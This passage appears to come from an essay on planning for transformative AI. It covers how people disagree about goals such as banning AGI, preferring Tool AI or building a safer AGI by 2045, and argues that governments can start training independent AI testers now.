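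Disagreement about the goal is harder to deal with. An earlier RAND study on ending all road deaths in the United States avoided it by inviting people who already shared that aim. People don't agree on what a good future with AI would be. Some participants in the *Singularis* group didn't even want the ten-hour week, because people can get satisfaction and status from their jobs. Foresight Institute's interviews suggest that most of the experts would prefer Tool AI, at least for now, but one of the people behind the project thinks they saw it mainly as a temporary stage to give society time to prepare for AGI. At some point, the steps towards a permanent ban on AGI must differ from those towards a safer AGI in 2045.

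Paths to different goals may not diverge for several years. Planners can write a path for each goal and compare the early steps. People who want to ban AGI need a way to detect it, people who want it later need to know when it is safe to proceed, and people who want it soon need customers and governments to trust it. All three groups need independent testers who understand the most capable systems. In the audit example, training those testers takes two years, half of the fastest schedule. A government can therefore start paying for this training now, before people agree on which future they want or when transformative AI will arrive.
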